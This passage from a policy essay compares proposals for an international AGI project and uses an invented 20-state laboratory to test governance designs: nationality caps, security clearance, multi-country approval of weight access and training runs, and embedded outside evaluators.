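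The newest plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought. It is modeled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would be the project's largest member by far.

| | MAGIC | Bridge-power partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all; the United States and China might start it | Mid-sized AI powers | The United States and eight allies as founders; others can buy in |
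| Leadership | Not specified | An appointed management that members oversee | A board of member governments, with one or more companies building the AI |
| Voting | Not specified | No formula | By share of ownership, with extra conditions for major decisions |
| Staff | Leading researchers worldwide, after security checks | Leading researchers, many of whom would return from abroad | Mostly the companies' own employees, presumably |
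| Secrecy | Extreme, with criminal penalties | Protection of trade secrets and some limits for national security | Protection against theft by states; model weights split between the founders |

None of the three has a quota for staff, a cap on any nationality or a rule on the head's nationality. MAGIC comes closest, because it would consider international representation when choosing researchers. But this is the last of four criteria, after expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, and applies only "as possible".

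### MAGIC: broad membership, narrow access

MAGIC's researchers would work in separate compartments on computers not connected to the internet. They would face background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. After leaving, they would be barred from similar AI projects, so they could not go home and work on a national project, as British scientists did on the atomic bomb after Los Alamos. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, adds formal security clearances.

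Hausenloy and colleagues recognize that including more countries could weaken security. They would let many countries join the ban and share the benefits, but limit the most sensitive research to a few people. Even researchers from member countries would see other results only after vetting. The plan has no rule on who would do the vetting. If the host country did it, it could exclude another member's scientists even with no formal power over appointments.

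Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. It is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs spied on the project for the Soviet Union. Model weights are also easier to steal than the means of making a bomb. A spy who copied the weights would have the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium.

MAGIC dates from a time when a proposal could start with models at about the level of GPT-4. By September 2026, Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, was calling on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti 2026).

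### Votes in the Intelsat plan

Forethought works out the voting in much more detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the production of advanced chips. Forethought proposes dividing ownership as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
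- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves
- 23 per cent for other countries and companies to buy in stages, though companies could not vote

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on the values it learns, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

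The United States could block any major decision, because the other members would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. Four smaller founders could also block one together, since that would leave only five founders in favour.

The two-thirds vote may constrain the United States less than it appears to. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the threshold counts only ownership that carries votes, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The United States would still need five other founders to agree, but it would not need anyone else's votes. If the threshold counted all ownership, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, barely enough to pass anything without support from other countries.

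Members' influence also depends heavily on which decisions count as major. Forethought's list does not include hiring or starting or pausing a training run. Members would have to approve a safety policy for scaling up AI by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could limit when the project trains a more powerful model. But the plan does not define deployment. If using a model inside the project to speed up AI research didn't count as deployment, the United States could decide on that use alone, perhaps long before members voted on releasing anything.

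Forethought's proposal supplements voting with controls over the data centres and model weights. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI. They could work even if every engineer were American, although the engineers would be best placed to get around them.

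### Accepting a dominant member or leaving it out

Forethought accepts American dominance because it thinks the likely alternatives, a US government project or private American companies, would give other countries even less say. It hopes the special rule for major decisions would be enough to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. It concedes that such a small group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population. It is tentative about the whole plan and calls the details "almost certainly off-base".

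Abecassis and colleagues see shared control as the reason to have a project. They argue that a country which depends on American or Chinese AI can lose access to it, have its data copied and end up using systems with other people's values built in. A country that avoids foreign AI would fall behind. The smaller founding countries in Forethought's proposal would have some protection against both problems, but the United States could still outvote them on everyday matters such as prices, unless the treaty said otherwise.

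The main objection to excluding the United States is that the partnership might be too weak. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 members had 79,000, or about 7 per cent as much. They project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. The partnership would still need chips from American companies, so the United States could slow it down without being a member.

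Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about recruiting researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who were born elsewhere and now work for American companies, and many of them may not want to move. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract them with good salaries, enough computing power and a commitment to responsible development.

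A partnership without the two leading powers would also have some members that are stronger than the rest. Much of the computing capacity the blueprint describes is in the EU, including large public machines in Germany and France. Members might receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions, which would favour the same countries. The blueprint proposes quick decisions and independent management but sets no limit on any member's votes or posts. It also suggests contributions in kind, which caused long disputes at ITER, though computing time is easier to replace than ITER's magnets.

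The choice between the two plans depends largely on how close the partnership could get to the best American models. Its members would have little reason to accept 52 per cent American ownership if it stayed only a few months behind, but if it fell years behind, they would share control of a much less important system. Abecassis and colleagues reply that even if the partnership never took the lead, it would train researchers, serve industries that need reliable AI and strengthen its members' position in negotiations.

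Forethought also wants the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, and suggests they could threaten to build their own AI or to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. A bridge-power partnership could therefore be a first step towards a joint project with the United States, on better terms than its members could get separately.

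## Applying the rules to a secret international AI laboratory

None of the three plans for a joint AI project limits how many researchers can come from one country, but members could add a limit when they negotiate the treaty. No laboratory of this kind exists, so any conclusion about a limit's effect is an inference. An invented example makes the reasoning easier to check.

Suppose 20 states set up a secret AI laboratory with 1,000 researchers. One member, the dominant state, pays half the budget, has 17 per cent of the members' combined population and hosts the main site.

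### How many posts would the dominant state get?

If the members borrowed the UN's formula for geographical posts, the dominant state's target would be about 304 researchers.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 0.40 × 1,000 ÷ 20 | 20 |
| Population | 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.17 | 8.5 |
| Payment | 0.55 × 1,000 × 0.50 | 275 |
| Midpoint | | 303.5 |

The UN's 15 per cent margin would give a desirable range of about 258 to 349 posts. The other 19 states would have an average target of about 37 posts each.

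A nationality cap of 20 per cent would allow the dominant state at most 200 researchers, 58 fewer than the bottom of its range under the UN formula. The cap would also be firmer than the UN's upper limits. But 200 is still four times an equal share and more than the 170 the state would get by population.

A government that pays for half of a laboratory might resent getting a fifth of the jobs, or it might not care much. The United States has kept its influence at ITER with a small share of the staff. The dominant state in the example hosts the laboratory and provides half the money, so it could probably give up a hundred research jobs without losing much control.

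### The fifty people with access

Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 researchers can access the model weights or approve a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The members would have good reason to keep this team small. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5 per cent with 50 people and 63 per cent with 1,000.

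A cap on the whole staff does not restrict who joins this team. The dominant state could fill all 50 posts with its own nationals and still have room for another 150 under the cap. In general:

largest possible share of the team = cap × total staff ÷ size of the team, up to 100 per cent

A 20 percent cap on a staff of 1,000 allows the dominant state 200 people, four times the size of the 50-person team, so the cap doesn't limit that state's share of the team. If managers picked the 50 without regard to nationality, about ten would come from the dominant state, but the rule doesn't require this. To limit the state to ten, the members would have to apply the cap to the team itself.

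The wider cap still has one use, which is to make the laboratory depend on at least 800 people from other countries, whose governments could threaten to call them home. Britain's team at Los Alamos was too small for such a threat to matter much. Forethought suggests that other countries could bargain with the United States in a similar way, by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects.

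But researchers might not obey an order to return home. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports on 100 Chinese researchers who were at American organizations in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China. China had not ordered them home, so this is only weak evidence of what researchers would do under real pressure.

### Where the researchers are

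A nationality cap also has to fit the available researchers. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traces where top AI researchers come from and where they work. It covers 10,280 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Nearly 60 per cent of them took their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States.

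The table uses figures on workplaces from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The last row is the remainder.

| Where top researchers work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Everywhere else | 26.5% | 25.2% |

*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead the ranking of workplaces and that Europe has lost ground.

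If the dominant state is the United States and China stays out, the other 19 members would have to supply 800 researchers. Only about 2,590 of the people in the study work outside both countries, and 800 is nearly a third of them. The laboratory would not need all its researchers to match the level of those in the study, and it could hire members' nationals who now work in America. Even so, under a 20 per cent cap it would have to leave some posts empty or fill them with weaker candidates, at least at first.

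If China were not a member, a laboratory that hired only members' nationals would exclude many of the top AI researchers now working in the United States. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA. A degree does not prove citizenship, however, and some of these researchers have since become Americans.

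Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who can build the most advanced models, since companies keep much of that work secret. The evidence on company teams is thin and mixed. 凤凰网 mentions a leaked list on which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also mentions an analysis by *The Economist*, which found that only 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree.

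Rankings of individual top scientists disagree even more. A list by a UN industrial development office and a Chinese company, which Peng described in the *South China Morning Post*, places half of the world's top 100 AI scientists in China. Abecassis and colleagues argued that most leading researchers have ties to other countries, using a ranking based on Google Scholar profiles with the label "machine learning". That ranking probably misses many people in China, where Google's services are hard to reach. If a treaty set quotas by "talent", countries would argue at length about whose list to use.

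### Who grants security clearance?

Whoever vets the researchers would have a large say in who joins the team of 50, because nobody could join without security clearance, a government's permission to see secret information.

The simplest arrangement is for the host to decide all security clearances. Suppose that the host, the dominant state, clears 90 per cent of its own 200 nationals and 20 per cent of the other 800 researchers. Its nationals would then hold 180 of the 340 clearances, or 53 per cent. If managers chose the team of 50 from those cleared without regard to nationality, about 26 members would come from the dominant state, although it supplies only a fifth of the staff. That state could give a plausible security reason for every refusal.

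Alternatively, each government could clear its own nationals, which would repeat the weakness that let Klaus Fuchs into the Manhattan Project. Worse, a government that wanted the weights for itself could knowingly clear its own spy.

Forethought's plan would have less of this problem because five of its nine founders already share intelligence. But Forethought concedes that a project with more governments could be harder to secure than a purely American one. The members would probably have to trade off broader membership against mutual trust, because clearance would be much harder for twenty states with no history of sharing secrets than for five that have shared them for decades.

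A joint clearance body might be a fair compromise. Officials from several members would apply one standard, hear appeals and report refusal rates by nationality to all member governments. In the example, refusal rates of 10 per cent for the host's nationals and 80 per cent for everyone else would at least need explaining. But the best evidence against a candidate may come from a secret informant or an intercepted message, and few governments would show that to 19 others.

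The laboratory could also reduce the number of people who need the highest clearance. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A similar system could let 950 people work in the laboratory without seeing the weights. But whoever sets the access rules decides what each member learns, as the Americans did in the Manhattan Project.

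### Dual nationals and former employers

A nationality cap needs a rule for dual citizens. Suppose 60 of the 800 researchers from other states are also citizens of the dominant state. If each person counts under only one nationality, the dominant state could have 260 citizens in the laboratory under a cap of 200.

The International Court of Justice treats a dual national as a national of the country where they ordinarily exercise civil and political rights. This test would work badly for the laboratory, because researchers would live near the site and many dual nationals would vote in the host country. Counting people against the cap of every country whose passport they hold would be simpler and harder to evade, although it would make dual nationals less attractive to hire.

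Counting staff by nationality also doesn't capture some of the host's influence. A researcher from India on a temporary visa could lose a home near the laboratory and their children's places in local schools if the host refused to renew the visa. The Soviet Union had similar influence over its staff at the UN through their careers at home. A treaty could give researchers and their families a right to stay that does not depend on the host's goodwill.

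Loyalty to a company could matter as much as loyalty to a country. The leading AI companies hire from all over the world, so a nationality cap would not prevent all 50 team members from coming from one company. In Forethought's plan, companies build the AI under contract, so one company would probably supply nearly all of the team. Researchers may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it, and either would give them a reason to pass on what they learn or to favour its methods.

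The laboratory could cap the number of people from any one employer, as the UN does on its AI panel, and bar its staff from owning shares in AI companies. The AI company Anthropic similarly says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A ban would be expensive for researchers, because those with the most relevant experience often have a large part of their wealth in such shares.

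### Checking a secret staff list

Outsiders can check UN staffing against the desirable ranges because the UN publishes staff numbers for each member state. A secret laboratory could publish similar totals for its 1,000 researchers without much risk.

Publishing nationality figures for the team of 50 is more dangerous. If the list shows one Estonian, a foreign intelligence service may quickly identify that person. The members could instead publish only whether the team complied with the cap, and let an auditor see the names. The auditor would need to make unannounced checks, because managers could otherwise move people in and out of the team around a fixed counting date.

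### Time limits and secrets

A time limit would stop one person, or a chain of friends, from holding a sensitive post for decades. It would also increase the number of people who know the secrets. Over nine years, 150 people would serve in 50 posts if terms lasted three years, and 100 of them would have left, compared with only 50 people serving if terms lasted nine years.

Departing researchers would take valuable knowledge with them. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets instead of patents, to avoid revealing technical details. Much of what the laboratory owned would therefore be in its researchers' heads. The dominant state would call their taking it home a leak, but a smaller member may have joined so that its scientists could do this, as British scientists did after the war. The treaty would have to settle whether it counts as a leak or a benefit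 of membership.

Some of this knowledge would lose its value faster than the knowledge from Los Alamos did. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI keeps changing this quickly, a paid break of a year or two before a researcher joined another project might protect a good deal of it.

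The members could also rotate people out of the team of 50 but keep them in the laboratory. That would limit each person's time near the weights without sending anyone home, and would avoid much of the loss of experience that has troubled the OPCW.

### When AI systems do much of the research

Staff quotas are based on the assumption that people do the work. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic gave this figure in September 2026. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at the company to AI. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further growth in the speed-up over the next year.

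A joint laboratory whose AI systems wrote most of the code could manage with far fewer researchers. The team's largest possible share under the formula would then depend on whether the sensitive team shrank too.

| Total researchers | Allowed under a 20% cap | Sensitive team | Largest possible share of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 100% |
| 200 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
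| 100 | 20 | 10 | 100% |

If the laboratory cut ordinary jobs and still needed 50 people with access, the general cap would begin to restrict the team. But automation would probably also concentrate control. The ten people who set the systems' goals, divide up the computing power and check the results could have more control than the rest of the staff combined, and one state could supply all ten.

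The number of researchers from each country would also become a poor measure of influence. If the dominant state's nationals were 20 per cent of the researchers but directed AI systems that used 60 per cent of the laboratory's computing power, their headcount would understate their role by a factor of three. Members could instead measure the computing power that each country's nationals control, which the laboratory would record anyway. This measure is also imperfect, because a safety test that uses little computing power can affect a decision more than an experiment that uses a lot.

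Having a mixed staff also offers some protection, but automation would weaken it. A government that wanted to train a secret model for its own use would need help from many researchers, and with 800 foreigners around, somebody would probably notice. If AI systems did the work, the government might need only a handful of people. Threatening to call researchers home would also be less effective, because the laboratory could carry on without most of them. But AI systems can leave a fuller record of their work than people do, which would help if someone independent kept the record and had time to read it.

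The AI systems could also have loyalties of a sort. Forethought wants limits on the AI's written principles that would prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person, much like the duty of UN staff under Article 100. The people who write those principles, train the AI to follow them and test whether it does would hold some of the most important posts in the laboratory. It seems sensible for those who instruct the systems and those who check them to come from different states.

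### Outside evaluators: METR at Anthropic

The members could also place outside observers in the laboratory who do no research. Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

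Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted contents.

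METR's assessment of the research speed-up, which it began in August, shows how such access can work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. They took no payment and could publish their main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

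Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. This would be less of a problem in a joint laboratory, where evaluators could report in full to the member governments and publish very little. But those governments might want the same secrets for their own companies, which would give the laboratory the same reason to redact that Anthropic had.

A month before the announcement, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A joint laboratory would also struggle with social ties, because few people can evaluate advanced AI and many of them know each other.

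The point about authority is stronger, but the problem is easier to fix. Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, whereas a treaty could guarantee evaluators' access and let someone other than the host decide on redactions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Six people with wide access and a right to report may learn more about a laboratory's decisions than 200 researchers working in separate compartments, but the six can't stop anything. METR and Anthropic are both American, so their arrangement is little evidence of whether a host government would tolerate foreign evaluators at a sensitive moment.

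### Comparing the designs

The members could combine several rules. The table applies each to the invented laboratory, and its entries are inferences.

| Design | What it would prevent | How a state could get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 on each state's nationals in the team of 50 | One state filling the team | Allies supply the rest | Some less qualified people in vital posts |
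| Approval of key actions by any four of six countries | One state copying the weights or starting a large training run alone | Bypass the software, or split up the run | Delay, and three countries can block an action |
| Three deputy directors, rotating every two years | One state monopolizing the top management | Wait for an awkward deputy to leave | Deputies leave soon after learning the job |
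| Common clearance body | The host keeping out other members' candidates | Withhold or invent intelligence | Governments must share sensitive files |
| Embedded evaluators | Large breaches going unnoticed | Restrict access or redact reports | More people know the secrets |

A nationality cap on the team would not stop allied countries from forming a bloc, just as the limit of one judge per country does not at the International Court of Justice. Three close allies with ten people each would hold 30 of the 50 posts. The members could also limit groups of allies, but they would first have to agree on which countries count as allies, and alliances change.

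Rotating deputies are probably the weakest of the five. With 20 states sharing three two-year posts, each state would get a turn about once every 13 years, and only six would have had one after four years. If the most important decisions came in those four years, the other 14 states would have had no deputy when they were made.

Requiring approval from several countries acts on the decisions themselves, so it would probably do the most to limit the dominant state. How reliably it works depends on whether particular countries must agree. Suppose that each country's approver is absent or refuses 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If four particular countries must all agree, they would fail to approve 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, of actions. If any four of six are enough, the figure falls to about 0.2 per cent. The second rule is therefore much more convenient, and it is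 no easier for a single state to abuse, because both rules require four countries to agree. In a political quarrel, though, several countries might refuse at once, and the real failure rate would be higher.

The approvers would have to understand what they were approving, which is one reason it matters what clearance they hold and who trains them. The rule's effectiveness also depends on who runs the computers. If the dominant state's engineers do, they may be able to copy the weights without approval.

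The members could not approve everything the laboratory does, because researchers and their AI systems would use the weights constantly and might run thousands of experiments a day. They would have to require approval only for moving the weights and for training runs above a certain size. Forethought proposes such a limit for training outside its project, where a member would need permission to use more than 10²⁷ calculations on one model. Inside a laboratory, a team could evade the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. An evaluator with access to the computing records would have a fair chance of spotting this, so the approval rule would be safer with embedded evaluators.
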